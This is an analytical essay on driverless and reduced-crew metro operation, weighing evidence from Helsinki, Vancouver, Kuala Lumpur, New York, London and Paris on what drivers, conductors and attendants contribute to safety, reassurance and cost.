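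The experiments give this some support, since the remote operators in the simulator were less tired. There is less evidence on how well they perform. Brandenburger's chart of workload, fatigue and performance mixes observed effects with hypothesised ones, and has no performance data for GoA3. A remote operator may also face a worse version of the Finchley Road problem, because they are called without warning to a train they have not been riding on and cannot put their head out of the door.

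The design also depends on the train detecting that something is wrong. A driverless train at Finchley Road would have done so, because its interlock would have shown that the doors were open. The train that hit another at Fort Totten would not have called for help, because its protection system registered the track ahead as clear. Even when a train does call, remote staff can only speak to passengers and operate equipment from a distance. At Finchley Road, a train with no staff aboard would have stayed safely at the platform with some doors open and some shut, while about 30 passengers waited for someone to tell them what to do.

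## Duties beyond driving and what replaces them on unattended lines

When something goes wrong on a train, the driver talks to the passengers, mainly because nobody else is there to do it. Around 2010, when Helsinki was planning to run its metro without drivers, Karvonen and colleagues asked what other work would disappear with the drivers. For *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), they interviewed 12 people, observed four at work and then held a workshop to discuss the material. They used core-task analysis, which starts from what a job has to achieve instead of the actions listed in its description.

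Karvonen and colleagues found that drivers keep track of what happens around the train and help the different parts of the metro communicate. Their follow-up, *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), drew on three linked studies and described drivers anticipating, interpreting and reacting to events. They concluded that a driverless metro that did not provide for this work could give worse service and become less safe.

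The studies are good evidence that drivers do this work, but not of how much harm it prevents, because interviews and observation can't show what would have happened if a driver hadn't reacted. The metro organisation also chose the participants. Helsinki's drivers were driving by hand. Metropolitan Area Transport Ltd's *Metro capacity and reliability improvement* (2022) describes the line's old protection system, which uses magnets beside the track to stop a train that passes a red signal. A GoA2 driver has more time to look around but may be less alert, so the findings may not apply to GoA2 lines.

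Helsinki never tested the warning. The city signed automation contracts with Siemens in 2008 and 2009 and expected driverless trains by 2013. But its older and newer trains had differently spaced doors, which made platform doors hard to fit. In 2012 the city decided to keep someone aboard to close the doors, and it planned to replace the drivers with lower-paid guards, according to the union branch site RMT London Calling. In January 2015 the city council backed ending the contracts because of delay and cost, though Siemens disputed the grounds (Railway Gazette International). Under new contracts announced in January 2026, Helsinki will get GoA2 by the end of the decade, with trains running unattended only when they reverse at the ends of the lines (Railway Gazette International). The original plan failed because of door problems and cost, so its failure doesn't show that the drivers' hidden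 work was indispensable.

### Noticing trouble on platforms

A driver entering a station can see someone on the track and brake, though often too late. Platform doors deal with this hazard better because nobody has to react. Their main drawback is that they lengthen stops. Barron, Canavan and colleagues, in *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros*, used data from 33 metros and found that the doors add between 4 and 15 seconds to each stop. The larger doors take longer to open and close, and passengers have further to walk between platform and train. Over 20 stops, the delay adds between 80 seconds and five minutes to a journey. Platform doors also don't help a passenger who collapses on the platform.

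Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain network relied on detectors instead. One line had pressure plates between the platforms and the other had optical sensors. McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014), by Gary McNeil, a former head of Toronto's GO Transit, describes what set them off and how often. Ten pounds of pressure was enough to trigger a plate, and a train running over a drinks can could produce that much. Birds and sheets of newspaper triggered the optical sensors. After SkyTrain adjusted the detectors for safety reasons in late 2013, alarms rose from just under 300 a month to about 450. Emergency braking rose from about 125 times a month to about 275, or nine times a day.

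Each alarm stopped trains until an attendant reached the platform, looked at the track and cleared it, which took from three minutes to more than fifteen. These alarms caused about half of SkyTrain's delays. McNeil suspected that staff had a "Cry Wolf" syndrome and so responded less urgently.

A driver would recognise a newspaper on the track and carry on, but a driver sees the track at a station only on the way in. A detector monitors it continuously and can stop a train that is still far enough away.

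Cameras could remove much of the delay by letting the control centre check an alarm without sending anyone, and McNeil recommended them for SkyTrain's platform edges. But they help only if someone is watching the right feed, and at Taichung nobody had the right station on screen until after the collision.

### Informing passengers and restarting trains

Controllers speak to passengers on unattended trains through loudspeakers and intercoms. A controller can address many trains at once, but knows less than a driver would about conditions on any one of them. A single fault can also cut off communication with every train.

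Restarting a failed train is harder from a distance. The control centre can reset some equipment remotely, and railways are developing ways to drive trains from a control room. Europe's Rail's *D38.9 Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) measured how long the separate steps of remote driving took and used the results to estimate the time saved in four real situations. In some, the savings were significant because nobody had to travel to the train. But remote driving sometimes needed extra staff, or new equipment where track switches still had to be worked by hand. It also depends on a working data link, and the train may have stopped because that link failed.

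In a 2016 study of good practice at fifteen metros with experience of planning or running automated lines, the Community of Metros found that unattended lines were generally more reliable than conventional ones, but that incidents on them could be harder to manage. The main reason is probably that someone has to travel to the train if remote control fails. If automation halved the number of failures but tripled the delay from each, passengers would lose 50% more time to delays.

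The evidence on reliability is also fairly thin. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* compared 23 lines and found better reliability, but described its data as limited. It estimated that unattended operation could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. Some of that reduction comes from removing the people who would otherwise be aboard when a train stops between stations.

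### Attended GoA4

Some metros with GoA4 lines put an attendant on every train for reasons other than running it, such as customer service. Researchers at Imperial College London's Railway and Transport Strategy Centre found this when they compared actual staffing on automatic lines. The name "Attended GoA4" comes from their research, which the Community of Metros summarises. The IEC's grades, by contrast, are based on the assumption that anyone working aboard is needed to run the train, so a line that can run unattended would be expected to do so.

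The border between GoA3 and GoA4 isn't sharp. The Imperial researchers cited London's Docklands Light Railway as an example of a line that needs attendants, because they close the doors. Yet Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, classes the same railway in its *Goal-setting Principles* as nominally GoA3 but technically able to run at GoA4.

Other metros put staff aboard only for a period after testing, to respond quickly to faults while a new line is unreliable. This reason is easier to check than customer service, since the operator can count the faults and withdraw the staff when faults become rare.

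A customer-service attendant may still be valuable in a breakdown, depending on what the operator has trained and equipped them to do. An attendant with the key and training to drive the train to the next platform can end the emergency, but one who lacks either can only keep passengers calm.

### Vancouver, July 2014

Twice within a week, trains on the unattended SkyTrain network lost contact with the computers in the control centre and stopped with no staff aboard.

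On 17 July a circuit board more than 20 years old failed in one of the four control computers and halted every train in its zone. The spare boards had different connectors, so technicians eventually borrowed a board from a training simulator. On 21 July an electrician using an uninsulated screwdriver short-circuited a power panel and blacked out the control room. Staff lost their radio, telephones, cameras and loudspeakers, and assumed that the trains had stopped too.

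The trains were in fact still running. To restore power, staff reset the main switch, which cut off the control computers and stopped the whole network. If they had known the trains were moving, they could have used a software procedure to bring them all into stations first.

| | 17 July | 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Trains stop | 4:38 pm | 12:25 pm |
| Passengers begin walking out | After about 30 minutes | After about 30 minutes |
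| Evacuation complete | 6:38 pm | After about 3 hours |
| Control computers working again | 7:50 pm | 1:13 pm |
| Normal service | 10:33 pm | 5:17 pm |

iNFOnews' *SkyTrain requires millions in upgrades to prevent system-wide shutdowns* described how passengers forced the doors and walked back to stations along the elevated track, beside electrified rails. When the control centre learns that a door is open, it has to assume that people are on the track and cut the power to that section. On the warm afternoon of 17 July, this stopped every train in the section and shut off the ventilation on board. A few people leaving one train could therefore force everyone on the others to walk as well.

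Staff reached the first train 24 minutes after the 17 July stoppage began. But SkyTrain's rules allowed only one train at a time to be driven manually, so an attendant already aboard and ready to drive could still have to wait. Some passengers waited nearly two hours.

The network had about 40 to 45 attendants and supervisors on duty for 33 stations and up to 58 trains. McNeil estimated that nearly half the trains in a major delay are at platforms, where passengers can get off. That would have left about 30 trains between stations on 21 July, fewer than the number of staff. Many of the attendants who reached stations helped passengers there instead of going to the stranded trains, even though only attendants were allowed to lead an evacuation. Sending attendants to the trains first might have helped nearly as much as having more staff.

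An attendant on every train could have spoken to passengers immediately, even with the control room's radio not working. On the older cars, which had no air conditioning, the attendant could also have shown passengers that the windows could be opened. If the rule on manual driving had been different, many trains could have reached a platform before anyone forced a door.

Attendants would have done much less to speed up the return to normal service. Staff had to enter each train into the control system separately, which took five to ten minutes per train, or nearly five hours for 58 trains even at the faster rate. The remedy was an automatic restart function, which SkyTrain had left out of a 1994 upgrade and which Vancouver's newer Canada Line already had.

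McNeil estimated that staffing every train would cost almost C$20 million a year, when SkyTrain's operating budget was C$107 million. He instead recommended spending about C$1 million a year on enough roving staff to reach a station within 10 minutes and a stopped train within about 20. That would have been soon enough in July, when passengers waited half an hour before leaving the trains.

TransLink (2014), the regional transport authority, accepted all 20 of his recommendations. According to the Cloverdale Reporter, TransLink acknowledged that passengers had by then started forcing the doors less than five minutes after a train stopped. Roving staff with a 20-minute target can't prevent that. An attendant already aboard might, although one person can't stand at every door of a train that holds up to 500 people. In June 2016 the automatic restart was still at the stage of a business case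 and supplier quotes, according to Pachal (2016), a local blogger.

Nobody was hurt in either evacuation, and McNeil treated this as evidence of a safe system. The trains did stop safely, and passengers kept to the walkway. But both evacuations took place in summer daylight, and he accepted that one on a winter evening could have been more complicated. Two evacuations without an injury are too few to show that walking out beside the rails is low risk.

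### Kuala Lumpur, May 2021

Having someone on hand to drive a failed train can also cause an accident. On the evening of 24 May 2021, one of the two onboard computers failed on a train on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya Line, so staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot. At 8:13 pm, it stopped in a tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. The second computer had failed too, and the control centre could no longer operate the train.

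A driver went to the empty train to reset its computers and drive it manually to Dang Wangi station, where it could rejoin automatic operation. The control centre held another train, with 213 passengers, at KLCC to keep the track clear. But the driver went the wrong way, towards KLCC, and the controller released the passenger train without confirming where the empty one was. Selangor Journal reported this sequence from the transport ministry's investigation. The trains collided head-on, at about 40 and 20 km/h according to Astro Awani.

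The driver and the controller did not check each other's work. The driver should have reported the track section numbers as the train passed them, which would have shown its position and direction, but did not, and the controller did not ask for them. Mohsen (2021) reported in *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* that the transport minister also said poor conditions in the tunnel might have made the numbers hard to see.

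Sources differ on the number of injuries. Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021) gives 47 serious and 166 minor ones, which would mean every passenger was hurt. The transport regulator later counted 65. Mohsen reported that 64 went to hospital, six of them to intensive care. The higher total probably includes people who needed no hospital treatment.

The official explanation has also changed. In 2021 the investigators found maintenance in order and blamed staff for not following procedures. In April 2026 the regulator upheld a RM100,000 penalty against the operator, Rapid Rail, for poor maintenance that had left a rail "unreadable in both directions" (Bernama's *Rapid Rail Fined RM100,000 For Failing To Ensure Track Safety* (2026)). This unclear phrase may refer to the same track markings that the driver needed to see, in which case the driver lacked information as well as care.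 Rapid Rail and its parent company had denied negligence when eight passengers sued them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Prasarana, Rapid deny negligence in May 2021 LRT crash* (2023).

Automatic operation had kept trains apart on this line for 23 years. It depended on trains reporting their positions, so when the empty train lost both computers, its only protection was a temporary block on the track that a controller could lift by mistake. The driver took over just as the usual automatic safeguards stopped working. Like the derailment at West India Quay, the collision counts as harm caused by a retained role, though here the passengers at risk were on another train.

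Some of the changes that followed added more human checking. By September 2021 the operator was sending two drivers on every manual run in a tunnel, one of them acting as a safety and compliance officer, with checklists and powerful torches. A second person might well notice that the train is going the wrong way, but would be reading the same markings in the same dark tunnel. The operator also capped manual driving at 20 km/h, although the empty train had been travelling at only about that speed.

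A larger protected zone around any train that loses contact is more promising, because it makes other trains stop further away whatever the driver does. The investigators' proposal to improve remote detection of such trains is also more promising, because the controller would no longer have to rely on the driver's report. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) lists this proposal among the long-term measures.

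The collision is also relevant to the advice to Vancouver. The rule that only one train could be driven manually at a time kept passengers waiting for up to two hours, so McNeil had good reason to want it relaxed. But the rule also limited how many trains could be moving at once without automatic protection. Letting staff drive several stranded trains at once will rescue passengers sooner, provided that nothing else can enter a section of track until equipment, and not just staff on the radio, has confirmed where each of those trains is.

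## Crew disputes in New York, London and Paris

After the collision in Kuala Lumpur, the operator put two drivers on every manual run through a tunnel. Most New York subway trains always have a crew of two, with an operator in the front cab and a conductor, usually near the middle, who works the doors. A computer now drives the trains on the L and 7 lines, but the operator and conductor are still aboard. The Transport Workers Union (TWU) wants state law to keep two-person crews, while the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, wants the option of one-person crews. London and Paris gave up the second crew member long ago, so the dispute there is about the driver.

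### The union's case

The union's argument has four steps:

1. A second crew member notices hazards that the driver misses.
2. Passengers need help from trained staff in an emergency.
3. Removing the second person therefore increases harm.
4. The law or the union contract should therefore fix the size of the crew.

The claim about noticing hazards is strongest at the doors. A ten-car New York train can be 180 metres long, so a conductor in the middle is within about 90 metres of every door, while an operator at the front may be twice as far from the last one. Cameras can make up for the distance, but only if the operator looks at them. At Notting Hill Gate in 2018, the driver started his train without leaving time to scan his monitors.

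But a conductor closes the doors hundreds of times a week and can fall into the same habit. In New York the conductor checks the platform and the operator relies on the result. If two people each independently caught 90% of trapped passengers, together they would miss only 1%, but with one person checking, the miss rate would still be 10%. The conductor's advantage is a better view, which matters most on long or curved platforms without good cameras.

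The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S4091* (2025) calls for trained staff "other than the engineer" on every train to help in an emergency. Its findings say that emergencies may occur in tunnels or on bridges, describe conductors as first responders in a terrorist attack, and cite a man convicted over a plot to bomb the subway. Investigators broke up that plot before anyone carried a bomb onto a train, so it is poor evidence for what conductors do. The findings also put the average rush-hour load at more than 10,000 passengers per train, several times what a train can hold. Oddly, they never mention the conductor's work at the doors at every stop.

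A second crew member is still useful in an emergency. An operator who is talking to the control centre or trying to restart a train cannot also walk through ten cars calming people, and an injured operator can do neither. Evacuations in London and Vancouver showed how useful it is to have someone already aboard. But a second person helps less than the first, and a crew of two still has more than a thousand people to look after on a full train.

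Whether removing conductors increases harm depends on what replaces them. Removing them without other changes would very probably make the doors more dangerous, but the danger might not increase if the railway also added cameras, a reliable door interlock and staff who can reach a stopped train quickly. LaborPress' *Safety for Workers First* (2025) quotes the bill's aim as maintaining "an acceptable standard of safety", but judging whether a railway meets such a standard would require a measurement of risk, which crew size does not provide.

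### The case for a smaller crew

Employers and budget groups argue that one person can do the work that technology hasn't taken over, that other cities already run trains this way without trouble, and that the money would do more good elsewhere. They conclude that managers should decide how many people a train needs.

In *MTA should eliminate some jobs to prepare for budget woes, watchdog writes*, Nessen (2026) reports that the operator on New York's L and 7 lines has few duties, one of which is to press a button every 20 seconds to show that they are alert. The Citizens Budget Commission, a business-backed watchdog, took this as a sign that the MTA could cut the operator's job without affecting service.

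That inference is too quick, because a list of duties doesn't show the work of watching the track. An operator who does it well for a year may never touch the brake. If the MTA removed the operator and kept the conductor in the middle of the train, nobody would be looking ahead. If it kept the operator and gave them the doors, the operator could still watch the track but would have a worse view of the platform. The two options would save a similar amount of money but leave different risks.

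The Effective Transit Alliance, a group that campaigns for better service, compared the bill to making every lift in the city keep its operator, according to Streetsblog's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*. A lift has doors on every floor that stay shut until the car arrives, and it cannot move with them open. Most New York platforms have no such doors. The comparison is a good argument for removing staff once platform doors are in place.

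The financial claims differ by a factor of more than forty, mainly because they cover different changes. Governor Kathy Hochul cited the lowest figure, up to $10 million a year to put conductors back on the few trains that now run without them. Reinvent Albany's *Please veto A4873/S4091, prohibiting MTA use of one-person train operation* (2025), a letter from four civic and business groups, gave $442 million as the saving from one-person operation on the whole system. Streetsblog NYC's *The Price Is Wrong* (2022), which covered the MTA's comparison of its costs with other cities', put the saving at half that.

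One way to weigh these sums is by how many deaths a second crew member would have to prevent to justify the cost on safety grounds alone. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.7 million in 2024.

| Change | Yearly sum | Deaths a year of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| Restore conductors to existing one-person trains (governor's figure) | Up to $10 million | Fewer than 1 |
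| Cut operators on the L and 7 (Nessen) | $36.5 million | About 3 |
| One-person operation everywhere (Streetsblog NYC) | $221 million | About 16 |
| One-person operation everywhere (Reinvent Albany) | $442 million | About 32 |
| One-person operation everywhere (Nessen) | $500 million | About 36 |

This is a rough guide because it leaves out injuries, delays and the comfort passengers take in seeing staff. But it would be a very large effect to prevent 16 more deaths a year than one operator with good cameras would. The MTA would probably save more people by spending the same money on platform doors, but nothing obliges it to do that, and the budget groups mostly want to close a deficit or run more trains.

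### The New York bill and the veto

Legislators had introduced versions of the bill in every session since 2009. The 2025 version, S4091 in the Senate and A4873 in the Assembly, would have required a conductor on any subway train of more than two cars. It passed the Assembly 144 to 0 and the Senate 57 to 2, according to Lassen (2025), in *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*.

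Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. In her veto memo, she said that it would cost as much as $10 million a year, reduce service and limit what the MTA could gain from new trains and signals. She also said that one-person operation "is safe", Streetsblog reported. The cost estimate covers trains that already run with one person, at certain times on the A, G, M and 5 lines and all the time on the shuttles. Ten million dollars is a small sum for the MTA, so the loss of future savings was probably the more important objection.

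John Samuelsen, president of the national TWU, called the veto "futile". John Chiarello, president of Local 100, the New York branch, said that the contract bars the MTA from expanding one-person operation unilaterally, and that trains would keep running with a conductor because that is safest. Legislators did not try to override the veto, although they had large enough majorities to do so.

Instead they passed a narrower bill in June 2026. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026) requires a conductor on every train "except where it is currently permissible" to run without one. The exemption removed the $10 million objection but also weakened the safety argument, since the G train may run with one person at the weekend and would need two on a weekday. Weekend trains are less crowded, which could justify the difference, but the exemption follows existing practice and has no threshold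 for crowding, train length or the view along the platform.

Hochul had opposed this bill too before the Senate passed it, according to Streetsblog's *Friday Headlines*. Signing it would change little in daily operation at first, because the contract already blocks wider use of one-person crews.

### The contract and the 2026 talks

When a contract protects conductors, the MTA can offer them higher pay, retraining or guaranteed work in exchange for a change in crew size, and the union can accept or refuse. A law removes crew size from negotiation, so the union keeps its conductors without giving up anything in return, and the MTA cannot secure a change no matter what it offers.

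The contract has held so far. In 2005 an arbitrator made the MTA put conductors back on L trains that it had begun running with one person. The Citizens Budget Commission's *Stabilized, for Now* acknowledges that any expansion of one-person operation requires collective bargaining and that earlier attempts were difficult. In the previous round of talks the MTA asked to run trains without conductors and the union refused, according to TWU Local 100's *Leadership Discusses Record-High $870 Million Contract With Members Across the Transit System*.

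Talks on the next contract opened in April 2026, and the main disputes were about issues other than conductors. The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions* (2026) reported that the MTA began by asking workers to contribute 12% towards healthcare instead of 2%. A tentative agreement in November included raises of 4% and 4.5% over two years and no increase in healthcare contributions. Local 100's executive committee rejected it by a wide margin on 20 November, mainly over harsher penalties for chronic absence. Chiarello then took it to the larger executive board, which seemed unlikely to approve it, and further bargaining might not start until the new year (The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026)). In late November there was still no new contract, and the conductors remained on the trains.

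The leaders' statements help to separate safety from jobs. Chiarello's claim that two people are safest could be tested against accident statistics. Those statistics could not settle Samuelsen's complaint that the budget commission wants to balance the books "off the backs of working people", which is about who should bear the cost of a deficit. Conductors have a legitimate interest in keeping skilled, well-paid work, and passengers have one in cheaper and more frequent trains, particularly with a 4% fare rise planned.

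Each side also uses the other's motives as evidence. A financial interest is a good reason to check a safety claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Reinvent Albany's *94% of World's Subways Operated by One Person* (2025) calls the bill a way to secure special advantage for a powerful group. Even if it is, conductors may still notice trapped passengers. Likewise, an employer that wants to save $500 million may be right that the second person adds little.

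### What a count of 400 lines can show

*How Many People Does It Take to Operate a Train?*, a study by New York University's Marron Institute, provided the most influential evidence in the New York dispute. It looked at more than 400 rail lines and found two operators on only 6% of them, while the rest had one or none. According to the institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*, this gave Hochul and the MTA a credible answer to the bill's supporters.

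The count covers Europe, Asia and North America and includes systems larger and busier than New York's, so it is very hard to argue that a big-city metro cannot work with one crew member aboard.

The figure is a share of lines, so a short shuttle counts as much as a trunk route with a train every two minutes. In its *Memo of Opposition* (2026), the advocacy group Reinvent Albany later stretched this to 94% of *trains* in major systems, which is a different quantity. The group's earlier press release gave the sample as the world's 270 biggest lines. New York's routes may also make up much of the 6%. Six per cent of 400 is 24 lines, and the subway has more than 20 numbered and lettered services, although the share depends on how the researchers counted them.

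A bigger problem is that the 94% figure combines two very different kinds of line. Some have one driver and open platforms, roughly what New York would have if it cut conductors. Others have no staff aboard but have platform doors and a purpose-built control centre. Evidence that the second kind is safe does little to show that the first is.

The memo used the figure to reply directly to the claim that two-person crews are needed for safety. Effective Transit Alliance's *An Open Letter Opposing the Renewed Legislative Push on Subway Staffing* (2026) went further and stated that these systems have operated safely. Eric Goldwyn, one of the study's authors, signed the letter. His opinion of the bill doesn't make the count wrong, but the count doesn't include accident data, so it can't be the basis for the letter's claim about safety.

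The wide use of one-person operation is still some evidence that it is safe. Regulators and newspapers in dozens of cities would notice if one-person trains regularly killed passengers, so a large increase in risk is unlikely. A small increase could go unnoticed for decades, because cities adopt one-person operation to save money and few keep a comparable line with conductors. One-person operation may also be safe only because of equipment introduced with it.

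The same advocates' letter of 2025 lists Philadelphia (1984), Chicago (1998), Boston (2012), Stockholm, London and Paris as older systems that switched. On those lines the tunnels and platforms mostly stayed the same while the crew changed. A researcher could compare door injuries before and after each switch, and subtract the change over the same years on lines that kept their crews. This would address the New York question much more directly than a count of lines.

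### London: the last person aboard

London had removed the last guards from its Underground trains by 2000, and the Victoria line never had any. The dispute there is about drivers on GoA2 lines. Both main drivers' unions, RMT and ASLEF, oppose driverless trains. They make the same argument about emergencies, which is stronger in this case because the change would leave no staff aboard.

The deep Tube tunnels partly support that argument. A train nearly fills the bore and has no walkway beside it, so passengers must leave through the end of the train and walk along the track. A member of staff who can arrange this is more useful there than on a line with a wide walkway at door level. But an operator could keep an attendant for evacuations without keeping a driver, as the Docklands Light Railway does, so the tunnels are a stronger reason to have someone aboard than to have someone in the cab.

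The employers' case has also changed over time. Around 2016 the trade magazine RailStaff expected the first driverless Tube trains within 10 to 15 years. Ramon Malla, who ran Barcelona's automated lines, told the magazine that automation gives staff more varied work and closer contact with passengers. His evidence came from metro operators, who may not be the best judges of how their staff feel. The magazine also noted that the industry tries not to advertise the savings from employing fewer people "too eagerly".

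In an internal assessment that reached the press in 2020, Transport for London estimated that converting the Underground to driverless trains would cost about £7 billion and concluded that it would be poor value. Much of the cost of such a conversion comes from new signals, new trains, and platform doors at old, often curved stations. The government nevertheless made further work on driverless trains a condition of its emergency funding in June 2021.

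Illustrative round figures suggest why the case is weak. If 3,500 drivers each cost £90,000 a year, removing all of them would save £315 million a year. Recovering £7 billion would take 22 years, before interest and the cost of attendants or roving staff. The case would be stronger on a line that needed new trains and signals anyway, because making them driverless would add less to the cost.

In 2026 every Underground passenger train still has a driver, and the new trains for the Piccadilly line have cabs. Union opposition is part of the reason GoA2 Tube trains keep their drivers, but so is cost, which is separate from safety. Transport for London would have had trouble justifying the expense of driverless operation even with the unions' consent.

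A related dispute on the main line produced a more useful answer about safety because it set conditions that both sides could check. Guards on the Southern network in the south of England struck in 2016 over plans to have drivers work the doors. The Office of Rail and Road concluded in January 2017 that this could be safe given suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff. A union can now ask, for example, whether the cameras at a particular platform are good enough, and the operator has to show that they are.

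### Paris: conversion by agreement

Paris has gone furthest in removing drivers from old lines. It opened Line 14 without drivers in 1998, then converted its oldest line, Line 1, which dates from 1900. RATP, the city's transport operator, did the work in stages while the line carried passengers. It first fitted platform doors at every station, mostly at night, and built a new control centre. It then ran driverless trains alongside those with drivers from November 2011 until it withdrew the last drivers in December 2012. It used the same method on Line 4, where driverless trains started running in September 2022 and had replaced all the others about 15 months later.

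RATP negotiated the change with its unions before the drivers' jobs disappeared, and it made no compulsory redundancies. Drivers could move to other lines or train for supervisory posts. This dealt with jobs and pay, so the unions had less need to defend the drivers' jobs as a safety measure. The offer was easier to make in Paris than it would be in New York, because RATP was converting one line out of many and could absorb a few hundred drivers on the others. A transit authority that hoped to remove every conductor within a few years would have no other lines to send them to.

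The shortest interval between trains on Line 1 fell from 105 seconds to 85, and controllers can now add trains for a concert or a football match without finding drivers for them. Driverless lines also keep running when drivers strike, as Lines 1 and 14 did in December 2019 while most of the metro was closed. Passengers see this as a benefit, but the remaining drivers lose some influence over their pay because their strikes stop fewer trains. A union could reasonably ask for something in return.

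The effect on incidents is harder to credit to automation. The platform doors on Line 1 keep people off the track, but RATP finished installing them before the first driverless train ran, so they would have had this benefit even with drivers still in the cabs. The months in between, when every platform had doors and every train had a driver, are the right comparison for separating the two effects, but they are too short to reveal a change in rare accidents.

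### Comparing accident rates

Line 1 illustrates a problem with most comparisons between GoA4 and GoA2. Automated lines tend to be new. They have straighter platforms, wider walkways and, at most stations, platform doors, any of which may explain a lower accident rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that open platforms cause ten serious injuries per 100 million passengers and platforms with doors cause two, whether or not the train has a driver. If 77% of stations on the GoA4 lines have platform doors, as UITP found, their average is 0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × 10, or 3.8. If 20% of stations on the GoA2 lines have them, their average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10, or 8.4. The driverless lines then appear more than twice as safe, even though removing the driver made no difference.

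A fair comparison would be between GoA4 and GoA2 lines that all have platform doors, with attended GoA4 lines treated separately. It would still miss some of what drivers do, because a driver who stops for smoke in a tunnel may prevent a disaster that happens once in thirty years, and a few years of figures will probably not include such a disaster.

On many metros, most deaths on the track are suicides, and platform doors affect these far more than crew size does. A total that includes suicides can therefore hide a change in the few accidents that a conductor might prevent, such as a passenger caught in the doors. Door accidents should be counted per departure, because passengers get trapped when a train leaves a station. Counting them per kilometre makes a line with closely spaced stations look dangerous merely because its trains stop more often.

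Even well-chosen figures may be too sparse to settle the question. The Effective Transit Alliance states in its letter that the MTA has run one-person trains safely since 1996, while Streetsblog dates the practice from 2005. Suppose that these trains have made 40 million departures, and that trains with a conductor have one serious door accident in every 50 million. The chance that the one-person trains have had no such accident is 45% if they are equally safe and 20% if they are twice as dangerous. A clean record would therefore favour equal safety over double the risk by only about two to one. At double the risk, the trains would need to make 75 million departures before the chance of a clean record fell to 5%.

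The MTA also chose which trains to run with one-person crews. Progressive Railroading's *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains* (2025) notes that these trains have fewer than ten cars, and most run on shuttles or at quiet times. A good record on them is therefore weak evidence about one-person operation of full ten-car trains at rush hour.

Studying near misses would give an answer sooner, because drivers and conductors stop for caught bags and coats far more often than anyone is seriously hurt. Cameras could record how long each object stayed trapped and who noticed it. The MTA could also close the doors on a dummy's sleeve on an empty train and count how often each kind of crew refuses to depart. A few hundred such tests would provide more evidence about the doors than another 20 years of service without a serious accident.

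### Who should set the crew

The union is right that a second person can see more of a long platform and that a trained person aboard helps in an emergency, though how much each helps depends on the platforms, the tunnels and the equipment. The general claim that removing the conductor increases harm is unproven. It probably does where the railway adds nothing to replace the conductor, but it may well not where the railway first installs good cameras or platform doors.

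It does not follow that a law should fix the crew on every train. Such a law would protect passengers on a curved platform without cameras, but it would still require the conductor after the MTA had installed platform doors that made the job redundant. A contract is a better way to protect jobs and pay, because the two sides can revise it and workers can be paid for what they give up.

The employers' conclusion that managers should decide alone is no better supported. Metrorail's managers made such a decision in 1995, when they abolished manual driving in bad weather without consulting their own safety office. A regulator that approves each line separately, as Washington's now does for automatic operation, could require the MTA to show, before it removes any crew, who or what will notice a trapped passenger and who will reach a train stopped in a tunnel. The union could challenge that evidence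 and bargain separately over what happens to the conductors.

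## Reassurance, accountability and blame as reasons to keep staff

A regulator could find that a conductor or attendant prevents very few accidents and still have reasons to keep one aboard. Passengers may feel safer with staff on the train, and there is a person to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Voters and politicians may also refuse to accept trains without staff. People in staffing disputes tend to treat these reasons as one, but a role can serve one well and another badly, and none of them is evidence that the role prevents harm.

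### What passengers prefer

Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 519 European residents for the Europe's Rail report on the human side of automatic train operation. About three in ten volunteered through social media, and the rest came from a commercial panel that paid them €1.50 each. Respondents read a description of each grade of automation and chose the one they would find most acceptable for their own travel. GoA3 came first with 47%, followed by GoA2 with 36%, GoA1 with 10% and GoA4 with 7%.

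Asked for their favourite option, only 7% of respondents chose fully unattended trains, and Lo and colleagues conclude that only 7% accepted them. Someone who preferred GoA3 might still be happy to ride a GoA4 train. Other answers showed less opposition. Asked to choose between human-driven and autonomous trains, 53% had no preference, 35% chose human-driven and 12% chose autonomous. On a scale from 1 to 5, general apprehension about autonomous trains averaged 3.0, the midpoint, while the importance of having staff aboard averaged 3.8.

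Of the respondents, 93% preferred a grade of automation with somebody on the train, but only 46% preferred one with a driver in the cab. An attendant seems to reassure passengers about as well as a driver does. The sample was not representative, since nearly half the respondents lived in southern Europe and 61% were men. Europe's Rail also deals mostly with main lines, and passengers may worry less on a metro where the next station is two minutes away.

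Earlier studies that Lo and colleagues review help explain the preference. Passengers feared falling ill or being assaulted with no staff nearby, and they didn't trust remote help. An attendant can help in either situation, so this kind of reassurance has a sound basis, though not all reassurance does. Fraszczyk and Mulley (2017) found that 60% of participants wanted a visible driver's cab even on a train where it would have no use.

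Acceptance is higher among people who have already used automated transport. In a survey by Pakusch and Bossauer (2017), 78% of all respondents accepted autonomous transport, as did 88% of those who had experience of it. Cogan and colleagues (2022) found that people who had used autonomous vehicles were three times as likely to strongly support driverless trains. Riding may have changed their minds, but people who like the idea may also be more likely to try it. A metro about to convert a line could settle this by surveying the same passengers before and after.

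### Helsinki's guards

If passengers get used to driverless trains, staff who are there to reassure them may not stay long. When Helsinki planned in the early 2010s to run its metro without drivers, unions feared that the guards would be there only to reassure the public and that the city would remove them after a few years. RMT London Calling, which spoke to two Finnish trade unionists, reported that 130 guards would replace the 83 drivers, because guards would often work in pairs for their own safety. Guards would earn €2,200 a month, while drivers earned €2,800 to €3,000.

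On these figures, the guards' pay would have come to €286,000 a month, compared with at most €249,000 for the drivers. The city would therefore have saved nothing on train staff until it cut the number of guards, which makes the fear more plausible. But the guards would also have been needed to close the doors, because the line had no platform doors. The site was campaigning against driverless trains in London. Helsinki dropped the plan, so nobody knows how long it would have kept the guards.

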